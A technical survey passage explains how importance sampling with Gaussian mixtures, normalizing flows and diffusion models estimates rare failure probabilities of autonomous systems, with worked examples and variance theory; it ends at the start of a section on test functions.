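# Normalizing flows, diffusion models and scenario generators as importance-sampling proposals for failures of autonomous systems

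## Estimating a rare failure probability with a learned sampling distribution

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating conditions under which the event happens often, then weighting each outcome to correct for the change in conditions. It is useful to engineers who build self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots and landing rockets, because a good system fails so rarely that ordinary simulation produces few failures or none. The engineers draw the simulated conditions from a distribution called the proposal, which is usually something simple like a Gaussian or a mixture of several Gaussians. Newer work builds the proposal from neural networks, which can represent much more complicated distributions, but how much the extra flexibility helps is an open question.

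A simulation of an autonomous system needs an input, $x$, that fixes everything left to chance in the run, such as sensor errors, gusts of wind and the behaviour of other drivers. This input can be long. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tested an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft out of a dive, with noise on six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, so $x$ was a list of 1,200 numbers. The nominal distribution $p(x)$ describes how likely each input is in real operation. Engineers typically build it from recorded data or expert knowledge (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling*). Any errors in it affect every number calculated from it. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical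 Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) takes $p$ as known and warns that a gap between $p$ and the real environment could make people overconfident in the system.

From each finished run the engineer computes one number, the performance function $f(x)$, which tells how close the run came to failure. For two cars at a junction it might be the smallest distance between them. The run is a failure when $f(x) \le \gamma$ for some threshold $\gamma$, so low values are bad. (Some papers flip the sign, and many use the names "robustness" or "limit state function".) The inputs for which the system fails make up the failure region. It may consist of several separate parts, the failure modes: a pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The failure probability is the total nominal probability of the region,

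$$P = \int \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \le \gamma\}\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Estimating $P$ is harder than finding a failure. Many search methods find a single failure, often the most likely or the most severe. But as Sinha and colleagues point out, showing that some failure exists is trivial for a system that drives in a city. The important questions for such a system are how often failures happen and which kinds are common.

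### What plain simulation costs

The obvious estimate comes from drawing $N$ inputs from $p$, running them all and reporting the share that fail. This is plain Monte Carlo. Each run contributes a 1 with probability $P$ and a 0 otherwise, which has variance $P(1-P)$, so the average of $N$ independent runs has variance $P(1-P)/N$. Taking the square root and dividing by $P$ gives the relative error:

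$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}.$$

Since $NP$ is the expected number of failures in the sample, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the engineer sees. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. The length of $x$ does not affect the precision, which is an advantage of the plain method. Its only drawback is that rare failures take many runs to collect. For a probability of one in a million, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, give $10^{10}$ as the number of runs needed for 1% relative error. To collect about a thousand failures of a simulated lunar lander, Delecki and colleagues ran it two billion times, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

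A small example from Sinha and colleagues makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and other researchers have since reused it as a test. The input is a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The "system" fails when $|x_1|$ and $x_2$ both reach 3, or in symbols when $f(x) = -\min(|x_1|, x_2)$ falls to $\gamma = -3$. Drawn on the plane, the failure region is two corners, one at the upper right and one at the upper left, equally probable. A standard Gaussian number reaches 3 with probability 0.00135 and lies at least 3 from zero in either direction with probability 0.0027. The product is $P = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}$. (The diffusion paper by Delecki and colleagues prints $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for this problem, about ten times too much, most likely through a slip in the exponent.)

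For a relative error of 10%, the formula gives $N \approx 1/(0.1^2 \times P)$, or about 27 million runs. A million runs would yield three or four failures on average. A hundred thousand would probably yield none, in which case the estimated failure probability would be zero.

### Sampling from somewhere else

Importance sampling starts from a piece of algebra. Multiply and divide the integrand by the density of another distribution $q$, the proposal, and the integral for $P$ becomes an average over $q$ instead of $p$. Drawing $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $q$ then gives the estimator

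$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i) \le \gamma\}\, w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w$ is the importance weight. If $q$ produces some failing input a thousand times as often as $p$ does, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimator is unbiased as long as $q$ gives some density to every failing input that $p$ can produce. To use it, the engineer must be able to draw samples from the proposal $q$ and compute its density at each one.

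For the two corners, let $q$ be an equal mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred on $(3, 3)$ and $(-3, 3)$. About a quarter of its samples fail. A sample at $(3.5, 3.5)$ gets the weight $2e^{-12}$, roughly $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. This proposal reaches a 10% relative error in about 1,800 runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs 27 million. It uses no neural network, but choosing it required knowing where the corners were, which nobody knows for a real simulator.

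There is a best possible proposal. It is the failure distribution, the nominal distribution restricted to the failure region and rescaled to total one:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \le \gamma\}\, p(x)}{P}.$$

Every sample from $q^*$ fails and has the same weight, $p/q^* = P$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the formula for $q^*$ contains $P$, the probability being estimated, so $q^*$ can only serve as a target to approximate. A bad approximation can be worse than not using importance sampling at all. Owen (2018) notes in the lectures *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give infinite variance.

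### The cross-entropy method and where Gaussians strain

The cross-entropy method is the standard way to approximate $q^*$ with a simple distribution. The user picks a parametric family of distributions and looks for the member with the smallest forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q^*$. The forward KL divergence penalizes a proposal for missing regions where $q^*$ has mass. For many families, the solution has an explicit formula. The best mean for a Gaussian is the importance-weighted average of the failing samples.

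Fitting the proposal requires failing samples, and at the start there are none. Kroese and colleagues therefore use a sequence of easier thresholds. They draw a batch from the nominal distribution, take the 1 to 10% of runs that came nearest to failure, and set a temporary threshold so that exactly these count as failures. They fit the proposal to these runs, draw a new batch from it, tighten the threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches the real one. They then compute the weighted estimate from a final, larger batch.

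The worked example is a project with ten activities, each lasting a random time with mean 1. Failure means that the longest chain of dependent activities takes at least 20. The temporary thresholds were 7.05, 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and 20. With a million samples in the final batch, the estimate was $1.72 \times 10^{-6}$, with an estimated relative error of 2%. Plain Monte Carlo with a million samples saw only three failures, which gave an estimate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ with an estimated relative error of 60%.

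So the method works very well when the family suits the failure region, but poorly when it does not, as when a single Gaussian is fitted to the two corners. The exact solution has the same mean and variance as the failure distribution. By symmetry the mean of $x_1$ is zero, and its standard deviation is about 3.3. About 64% of the samples then fall between the corners, where $|x_1| < 3$ and there are no failures, and only 31% are failures. The fit in $x_2$ is worse, though the problem is harder to see. The mean is 3.28 and the standard deviation is 0.27, which is so narrow that the weights grow without limit as $x_2$ increases, and the estimator has the infinite variance that Owen warns about. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same gap with a proposal that puts many of its samples between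 two failure modes.

A mixture of two Gaussians removes the valley, provided that each component settles on a different corner. In practice, the user must guess the number of components, and if no early sample lands near a failure mode, no component moves there. Curved regions are also hard to fit because the contours of a Gaussian are ellipses, and an ellipse that covers a thin crescent also covers the space inside its bend. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, argue that a Gaussian mixture may need many components and many rounds of updating to fit such shapes.

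Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, describe Gaussian mixtures as a common choice of proposal and explain why they become fragile when $x$ has many entries. In their F-16 test $x$ has 202 entries, so a full covariance matrix for one Gaussian holds 20,503 separate numbers. They fitted eight components in each round to the best 2,000 of 10,000 samples, or about 250 per component, and a full matrix estimated from so few points is close to singular. To avoid this, they let each component vary freely in only eight learned directions and add uniform noise in the rest. They preferred this to a neural proposal, which they say handles high dimensions well but is computationally expensive. Anyone who reports a gain from a neural proposal should therefore state which simple proposal it outperformed.

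### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple noise into samples of a complicated distribution through an invertible map. Call the noise $u$, usually a standard Gaussian vector, and the map $T$, so that $x = T(u)$. Both $T$ and its inverse must be differentiable. The density of $x$ then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, take as the starting point of their review:

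$$q(x) = p_u(u)\, \left|\det J_T(u)\right|^{-1}, \qquad u = T^{-1}(x).$$

Here $J_T$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $T$. Its determinant measures how much $T$ stretches a small volume around $u$. The probability inside that volume stays the same, so the density falls where $T$ stretches space and rises where it squeezes space.

For a general map in $D$ dimensions, computing the determinant takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, which is too many when $D$ is large. Flow designers therefore build $T$ from layers whose determinants are quick to compute. The most popular is the coupling layer, which splits the vector into two parts and leaves the first unchanged or rescales it by constants. It then feeds the first part to a neural network, which outputs a scale and a shift for each entry of the second part.

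In two dimensions one can do this by hand. Let the layer compute

$$x_1 = 3u_1, \qquad x_2 = a(u_1)\, u_2 + b(u_1),$$

where the network supplies $a$ and $b$. Draw the noise $u = (1.1,\ 0.4)$, and suppose that for $u_1 = 1.1$ the network outputs $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$. The sample is $x = (3.3,\ 3.2)$, which lies in the right-hand corner of the example and counts as a failure. The noise had density 0.080. The layer stretched the first direction by 3 and squeezed the second by half, so the determinant is 1.5 and $q(x) = 0.080/1.5 = 0.053$. The nominal density at $x$ is $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$. The importance weight is the ratio of the two, $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$.

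The inverse is as easy to compute. From $x_1 = 3.3$ we recover $u_1 = 1.1$, run the network forward on $u_1$ to get 0.5 and 3 again, and solve for $u_2 = (3.2 - 3)/0.5 = 0.4$. This never requires inverting the network, so the network can be as complicated as we like.

If $a$ and $b$ were constant, this layer would only produce another Gaussian. Because they vary with $u_1$, the cloud of samples can bend, for example rising wherever $|u_1|$ is large. A single layer of this kind still leaves $x_2$ Gaussian for any given $x_1$, so practical flows stack many layers and swap the roles of the entries between layers. Importance sampling needs both sampling and density evaluation. Other designs are more expressive per layer, but one of these operations is slower than the other. In a masked autoregressive flow, where each entry depends on all the entries before it, the slower operation takes about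 $D$ times as long.

However many layers a flow has, it cannot split a single Gaussian into separate pieces, because a smooth invertible map keeps connected regions connected. A flow that starts from one Gaussian therefore leaves a thin bridge of samples between failure modes. Helal and Elvira pass several Gaussians through one shared flow, so that different Gaussians can map to different failure modes.

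### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model also turns noise into samples, but by many small random steps. Training begins with the opposite process. Take a real example $x_0$, shrink it slightly, add a little Gaussian noise, and repeat:

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\; x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\; \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise and $\beta_k$ is a small number fixed in advance. With $\beta_k = 0.02$ throughout, 500 steps leave less than 1% of the original signal, and the result is practically pure noise. The network trains on the reverse task: given a noisy $x_k$ and the step number $k$, it predicts the centre of the distribution of the slightly cleaner $x_{k-1}$. To generate something new, the user draws pure noise and applies the network step by step down to $x_0$, adding a little randomness on the way.

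Such a model can also be conditioned on performance. Delecki and colleagues store each simulated disturbance with the resulting value of the performance function, and give the network that value as an additional input. After training, they can specify a performance value, such as the failure threshold, and generate disturbances meant to produce it. A generated disturbance may still prove harmless, so they simulate every sample and record the actual result.

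Diffusion models are straightforward to sample from, but their flexibility makes the density $q(x)$ needed for an importance weight computationally intensive to evaluate. A flow reaches each $x$ from exactly one $u$, whereas a diffusion model can reach the same $x_0$ along infinitely many noisy paths, so its density at $x_0$ is an integral over all of them.

### Three uses of a learned model

Researchers use these networks in three different ways but often describe them as if they were the same. Delecki and colleagues, for example, compute no importance weights in their diffusion paper, and their trained model does not give a failure probability. Yet they call the model a proposal distribution, and Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer list it among importance-sampling methods.

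A learned model serves as a weighted proposal in the strict sense when it supplies the samples, its density goes into the weights, and the output is an estimate of $P$. *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows* (2023) uses a series of flows for increasingly rare events, the last of which becomes the proposal. Helal and Elvira use their mixture of flows as the proposal. Instead of a flow, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer train a network that reads the current state of the simulated system and outputs a Gaussian for the next disturbance only. The weight of a whole run is then the product, over all time steps, of each disturbance's nominal density divided by its proposal density. With any of these methods, one can compare the estimate with a known answer, if there is one, and count the simulations used.

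Sinha and colleagues instead use flows to change coordinates within a different kind of estimator. They move a population of samples through a sequence of distributions, from nominal behaviour towards failure, and multiply the estimated ratios between adjacent distributions. Each ratio is easier to estimate when the two distributions overlap, so they increase the overlap by training a flow at every step to map the samples to an approximately standard Gaussian. An invertible map leaves the true ratio unchanged, so a mediocre flow reduces precision but does not change the quantity being estimated. They describe it as a "side benefit" that the trained flows could also serve as importance samplers.

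Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues also change coordinates, but their method relies more on the flow. They train it on ordinary simulation outcomes, then fit conventional proposals in the space of the noise $u$, where the outcomes look roughly Gaussian. They use the flow's own density as the nominal density, so if the flow gets the tail of the outcomes wrong, the estimated probability will be wrong however many samples they draw.

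Finally, a model can generate failures without importance weights, as the diffusion model does for the F-16 autopilot. After training, 69% of the disturbances it generated made the autopilot fail, while the failure probability under nominal disturbances was about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. The 69% is the sampler's failure rate, so it does not indicate how often the aircraft would fail in service. The samples may be enough for an engineer who wants to see how the autopilot fails and repair it, but estimating the failure probability from them would require $q(x)$ for each one.

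## What theory requires of a learned proposal

The weighted estimate of $P$ is unbiased only if $q(x)$ is positive at every failing input where $p(x)$ is positive. If $q$ is zero on a part $B$ of the failure region, no run starts from an input in $B$, and the estimate converges to $P$ minus the nominal probability of $B$ as the number of runs grows. The sampled failures still have ordinary weights, so the sample looks normal.

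A flow or diffusion model driven by Gaussian noise usually gives every input some density, which formally satisfies the condition. But if its samples land in some failure mode only once in a billion runs, an engineer with a budget of 100,000 runs will almost certainly miss that mode and leave it out of the estimate, just as if the density there were zero.

### How the mismatch sets the error

Dividing the estimator by $P$ turns each term into a ratio between the failure distribution $q^*$ and the proposal:

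$$\frac{\hat P}{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{q^*(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

When $x$ comes from $q$, this ratio has mean 1. Its variance is the chi-square divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal. The runs are independent, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int \frac{q^*(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - 1\right) = \frac{\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,q)}{N}.$$

Setting $q = p$ gives $\chi^2 = (1-P)/P$, the plain Monte Carlo result. In the two-corner example that is about 274,000. For the mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians centred on the corners it is about 18, which is why 1,800 runs were enough for a 10% error. (Neural bridge sampling multiplies a chain of estimated ratios, and its error follows a different formula.)

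The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a useful lower limit. For any set $B$ of inputs,

$$1 + \chi^2(q^*\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; \frac{q^*(B)^2}{q(B)},$$

where $q^*(B)$ and $q(B)$ are the probabilities of $B$ under the two distributions. Let $B$ be the left-hand corner, which holds half of the failure probability, and suppose that a trained proposal sends one sample in a million there. Then $\chi^2$ is at least 250,000, however well the proposal fits the right-hand corner. That is almost as bad as plain Monte Carlo.

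Small errors also compound when $x$ is long. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how the chi-square divergence determines the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative and is roughly $N/(1+\chi^2)$. In *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, Gabrié (2026) considers the case where the coordinates are independent under both the target and the proposal. The factors $1+\chi^2$ for each coordinate then multiply, so the effective sample size falls exponentially with dimension. If each of the 1,200 numbers in the F-16 input had a divergence of only 0.01, the product would be $1.01^{1200}$, or about 150,000, and 150,000 runs would have an effective sample size of about one. Real inputs are not independent, but the calculation shows why a flow that looks accurate in each coordinate can still be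 a poor proposal.

### How many samples are enough

The variance can be a pessimistic guide. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, asked instead when the estimate is close to the truth with high probability. For a rare event their answer is a sample size of about

$$N \approx \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q) = \int q^*(x)\,\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

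Let $t$ be a number larger than the typical fluctuations of $\log(q^*/q)$ under $q^*$. A sample of size $\exp(\mathrm{KL}+t)$ is enough, and one of size $\exp(\mathrm{KL}-t)$ is too small. For plain Monte Carlo, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is exactly $1/P$. For the mixture centred on the two corners, the KL divergence is 2.5, so $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 12. A dozen runs will not give a 10% error, because the result only gives the rough sample size at which the estimate begins to settle near $P$.

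The two criteria can disagree widely. One of their examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to learn about 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL criterion gives about 3,700 samples, though fluctuations could change this by a factor of 50. The variance criterion gives 2.8 million.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance computed from the weighted samples. In the coin example, this computed error stayed fairly small up to a million samples and misrepresented the actual error. They suggest watching the largest weight's share of the total weight, but they also construct a case that defeats this check. Half of the target's mass sits on one point that the proposal rarely produces, and until a sample hits that point, all the weights are equal and the check shows no problem. A failure mode that no sample has reached can go undetected in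 the same way.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpened the result into an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The relative error vanishes in the limit if and only if $q^*/q$, evaluated at an input drawn from the failure distribution and divided by the number of runs $N$, tends to zero in probability. In practice, almost all of the failure probability must lie where $q^*/q$ is well below $N$. They also show that the share of samples that fail is at least $\exp(-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q))$, so a good fit guarantees many failures. The converse does not hold, because a proposal can produce many failures from one small part of the failure region.

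### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The divergence in these results is the forward KL divergence, the one that the cross-entropy method minimizes. It averages over the failure distribution and is infinite if $q$ is zero where failures have nominal probability, which is why it penalizes omissions so heavily. To see how a method can minimize it without knowing $P$, split the logarithm. The term $\int q^*\log q^*$ does not depend on the proposal, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing

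$$\int q^*(x)\log q(x)\,dx = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\le\gamma\}\,\log q(x)\big].$$

This is the average log-density that $q$ gives to failing inputs. The unknown factor $1/P$ does not affect where the maximum lies, and weighted samples from an earlier proposal can estimate the expectation. The same objective works for a Gaussian, a mixture or a flow.

The reverse KL divergence, $\int q\log(q/q^*)$, averages over the proposal, so training samples can come from $q$ itself. It is infinite if $q$ puts any mass on harmless inputs, where $q^*$ is zero, so users replace the sharp failure boundary with a smooth one. It only weakly penalizes a proposal for missing failure regions. If $q$ is the failure distribution restricted to the right-hand corner, which holds half the failure probability, and rescaled, the reverse divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the forward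 divergence is infinite. Every sample then fails and has weight $P/2$, so the estimator has zero variance but returns half the true failure probability.

Neither divergence bounds the variance. Jensen's inequality gives $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q) \le \log(1+\chi^2(q^*\,\|\,q))$, so a small chi-square divergence implies a small forward KL divergence, but the converse is false. The forward KL divergence averages the logarithm of $q^*/q$, while the chi-square divergence averages the ratio itself. A region where the ratio is very large but failures are very rare therefore adds little to the KL divergence and can make the chi-square divergence infinite.

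### A good fit with infinite variance

The vertical direction of the two-corner example, taken alone, shows how this happens. Let $x$ be a standard normal number, and let failure mean $x \ge 3$, so that $P = 0.00135$. Beh and colleagues give a closed form for the cross-entropy fit, the Gaussian matched to the mean and variance of the failing inputs. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density,

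$$m = \frac{\varphi(3)}{P} = 3.283, \qquad s^2 = 3m + 1 - m^2 = 0.0706.$$

The variance of the estimator depends on the integral of $p^2/q$ over the failure region. Leaving out constants, the integrand is

$$\exp\left(-x^2 + \frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2}\right) = \exp\left(-x^2 + 7.09\,(x-3.283)^2\right).$$

For large $x$ the positive term wins, the integrand grows without limit, and the integral is infinite. The same happens for any Gaussian proposal with $s^2 < 1/2$ when the failure region stretches to infinity. A wider Gaussian centred on the threshold avoids the problem:

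| | Matched Gaussian, variance 0.07 | Gaussian at 3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that fail | 86% | 50% |
| Forward KL divergence | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| Sample-size scale, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Chi-square divergence | infinite | 3.4 |

The matched Gaussian is clearly better by KL divergence, and it would also look better in a small experiment. The largest $x$ among a thousand samples would typically be about 4.1, and the variance computed from weights up to that point is near $0.6/N$. But this calculation leaves out rare inputs with very large weights. An input of 5 has a weight of about 1,200, while the failure probability being estimated is 0.00135, and the proposal produces values above 5 only once in 20 billion samples.

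This matters more to an engineer who wants a confidence interval than to one who wants only an estimate. With a thousand runs, the condition of Beh and colleagues fails only beyond $x \approx 4.6$, where less than 0.2% of the failure probability lies, so the typical error is small. They prove that as the threshold rises, the forward KL divergence of the matched Gaussian tends to $\tfrac12\log(2\pi/e) \approx 0.42$, so the estimate converges with any growing number of runs, however rare the failure. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, likewise notes that an estimate can have infinite mean squared error but a moderate average absolute error. But a standard error computed from the samples estimates a quantity that does not exist, so the usual confidence interval has no justification. Beh and colleagues also conjecture that once the budget is large enough for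 plain Monte Carlo to work, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than the matched Gaussian.

Changing the divergence does not fix the defect. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) fitted Gaussian proposals to a failure event defined as values above 4. Minimizing the forward KL divergence gave a proposal variance of 0.047, and minimizing a smoothed reverse KL divergence gave 0.43, both below one half. They prove that a Gaussian mixture has finite estimator variance if the nominal distribution is Gaussian and the covariance of every component exceeds half the nominal covariance. As they point out, a finite variance can still be large, and the guarantee no longer holds if a flow then transforms the mixture.

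### When flows share the defect

For the same reason, a flow can have tails that are too light, and this is unavoidable if the target is heavy-tailed and the architecture makes the flow a Lipschitz map of Gaussian noise. A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda x}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$. The Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed and the Gaussian is light-tailed. A map is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor $M$. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini et al., 2019) proves that no Lipschitz map $T$ can turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. Because $|T(u)| \le |T(0)| + M|u|$, a sample can be far out only if the noise $u$ was far out too, which is very rare for Gaussian noise.

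Suppose gusts of wind have a heavy-tailed nominal distribution and arbitrarily strong gusts cause failures. If $B$ in the lower bound above is the set of gusts stronger than $r$, then as $r$ grows, $q(B)$ falls like a Gaussian tail and $q^*(B)^2$ falls more slowly, so $q^*(B)^2/q(B)$ grows without bound. The variance is therefore infinite for every Lipschitz flow with Gaussian noise, however long it is trained.

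*Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) classifies two of the most popular designs as Lipschitz: RealNVP, which uses the coupling layers described earlier, and neural spline flows. But a coupling layer that computes $a(u_1)\,u_2 + b(u_1)$ with a varying scale $a$ is not strictly Lipschitz, because its slope in $u_1$ grows with $u_2$. The argument still holds if $a$ has an upper limit and $b$ grows at most linearly, because the output then grows at most linearly with the noise. If $a$ can grow exponentially, heavy tails become possible.

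The two standard remedies are to replace the Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise, as Jaini and colleagues do, and to add a transformation that is not Lipschitz, as *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) does. Heavier-tailed noise causes a problem when different inputs need different tails, because layers that mix the coordinates spread the heaviest tail to the other coordinates.

When the nominal distribution is Gaussian, no theorem forbids a flow from having wide enough tails, but training gives little information about them. In the one-dimensional example, the exact map from standard normal noise to the failing inputs has a slope of 0.23 at $u = 0$ and 0.68 at $u = 3$, and the slope approaches 1 only far beyond that. For the estimator to have finite variance, the proposal's tail variance must be above one half, which means a slope above 0.71. A batch of a few hundred training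 samples will contain almost nothing beyond $u = 3$, so the outer slope depends on how the network extrapolates. If the flow continued the slope it had learned at $u = 3$, the estimator would have infinite variance.

### Failure regions in separate pieces

A flow keeps connected regions connected, so no flow from a single Gaussian can exactly reproduce the distribution of the two corners. Invertibility adds further restrictions. For example, an invertible continuous map cannot create a hole, so a flow in the plane cannot exactly reproduce a ring-shaped failure region.

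These results rule out a perfect match but allow an arbitrarily close one, provided the map is steep enough. To put only 1% of its samples in the gap between $x_1 = -3$ and $x_1 = 3$, a one-dimensional flow must cover a distance of 6 within a noise interval of width 0.025, a slope of 240. Inside each corner, the slope is near 0.2. If the architecture limits the slope to 10, at least 24% of the samples land in the gap.

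Samples in the gap do little harm because they count as zero, which wastes those runs but leaves the estimate unbiased. It is far worse if training produces a smooth map that misses one corner, because the lower bound on $\chi^2$ then applies. Gabrié's review reports that common flows have trouble separating Gaussian mass into disconnected modes, and that the effective sample size shrinks with dimension even when the flow reaches every mode.

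### The density of a diffusion model

A diffusion model avoids the restrictions on invertible maps, because its sampler adds fresh noise at every step. The difficulty is the density $q(x)$, and Gabrié describes the usual way to compute it. The trained network supplies an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data at each noise level. From the score one can build an ordinary differential equation, the probability-flow equation, which moves a noise vector to a sample without any further randomness. If the score were exact, this equation would give the same distribution as the random sampler at every moment. Writing $v$ for the velocity that it assigns to a point, the log-density of the final sample is

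$$\log q(x_T) = \log p_u(x_0) - \int_0^T \nabla\!\cdot v(x_t, t)\,dt,$$

where, in this formula only, $x_0$ is the starting noise and $x_T$ the finished sample. This is the change-of-variables formula in continuous form, since the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v$ measures how fast the motion expands a small volume.

The divergence is slow to compute because it is a sum of $d$ derivatives, and computing it exactly takes about $d$ backward passes through the network at every time step. For a 1,200-number disturbance and 100 steps, that is about 120,000 passes per sample. Hutchinson's estimator replaces the sum with a random projection that needs only one pass per step, but it adds noise. Solving the equation in finite steps adds another error. If the score is imperfect, the equation and the random sampler also have different distributions, so a density from one is not correct for samples from the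 other. Drawing the samples with the equation itself removes this mismatch but not the numerical errors.

Errors in $\log q$ enter the weights exponentially. If the computed log-density is too low by 0.001 per coordinate, the total error over 1,200 coordinates is 1.2, and every weight is 3.3 times too large. Random errors also bias the weights, even when their mean is zero, and running more simulations does not reduce this bias. If the noise in $\log q$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the weights are too large by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ on average, or by 0.5% for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 65% for $\sigma = 1$.

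A cheaper option is the variational bound on which diffusion training rests. In the notation of the earlier section, where $x_0$ is the clean sample and $x_1,\dots,x_K$ are its noisier versions, let $r$ be the density of the fixed noising process and $q(x_{0:K})$ the model's density for the whole path. Then

$$\log q(x_0) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log \frac{q(x_{0:K})}{r(x_{1:K}\mid x_0)}\right].$$

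Every factor in the lower bound is an explicit Gaussian density. Replacing $q(x_0)$ with this bound makes the weights too large, so the estimated failure probability is biased upwards. For a safety case, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, but the size of the error in each weight is unknown and varies from sample to sample.

One can also avoid computing $q(x_0)$ by weighting the whole path with $p(x_0)\,r(x_{1:K}\mid x_0)/q(x_{0:K})$. The weighted failures, averaged over the model's paths, give exactly $P$ because the density $r$ integrates to one over the noisy steps. The sampler must add noise at every step, including the last. The variance is higher because two paths to the same disturbance can have different weights.

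### Error bounds for a proposal learned from samples

The results so far treat $q$ as fixed, although a learned proposal depends on random training samples. Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026), in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, analysed a procedure with two stages. The user first fits a density $\hat q$ to $M$ samples from the target, then draws $N$ new samples from $\hat q$ and weights them. Let $\Delta$ be the expected value of $\int|\hat q - q^*|\,dx$. Applied to a failure probability, with the failure distribution as the target, their general bound becomes

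$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat P}{P}-1\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\Big(1+(4N\Delta)^{1/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

which is of order $N^{-1/2} + \Delta^{1/2}$. The bound holds for finite $N$ and does not need a finite variance, but it is loose. With $\Delta = 0.02$, a very good fit, and 10,000 runs, it guarantees an average relative error of at most 33%. With unlimited runs the guarantee improves only to $2\sqrt{\Delta}$, or 28%.

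They also show that the second term cannot simply be dropped. Their counterexample has two equally likely modes. With probability $2^{-M}$, all the training samples come from the left mode. Samples from the fitted density then almost never land in the right mode, and for any $N$ there is a target narrow enough to keep the error above a fixed constant.

To obtain a rate in $M$, they assume that $\hat q$ is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training sample. For independent training samples in $d$ dimensions, the error is then of order

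$$N^{-1/2} + M^{-1/(d+4)}.$$

Halving the second term takes $2^{d+4}$ times as many training samples, or 64 times as many in two dimensions and 16,384 in ten. Mixing in a fixed broad density restores the $N^{-1/2}$ rate under extra conditions on the tails, but more training data still helps only slowly in high dimensions.

The rate also requires a smooth target whose tails decay fast enough. A failure distribution is usually not smooth, because its density drops abruptly to zero at the edge of the failure region. Aeckerle-Willems and colleagues note that the training samples may instead come from a smoothed version of the distribution, as is common in rare-event work.

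Adaptive neural training satisfies only some of the theory's assumptions. The general bound covers any random proposal, including a flow, as long as $\hat q$ is positive wherever failures can occur and the engineer makes the final estimate from new runs drawn after training. The estimate is then unbiased, however badly the training went. But the kernel rate no longer applies, and the analysis gives no other rate for $\Delta$. The kernel rate assumes training samples from the target, whereas an adaptive method draws them from its own earlier proposals, which may already have lost a failure mode. The method also fits a network by an optimization that may stop far from the best fit.

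## Tests on functions whose failure probability is known

The failure probability of a test function is known from another source, so an estimate that misses a failure mode is noticeably too low.

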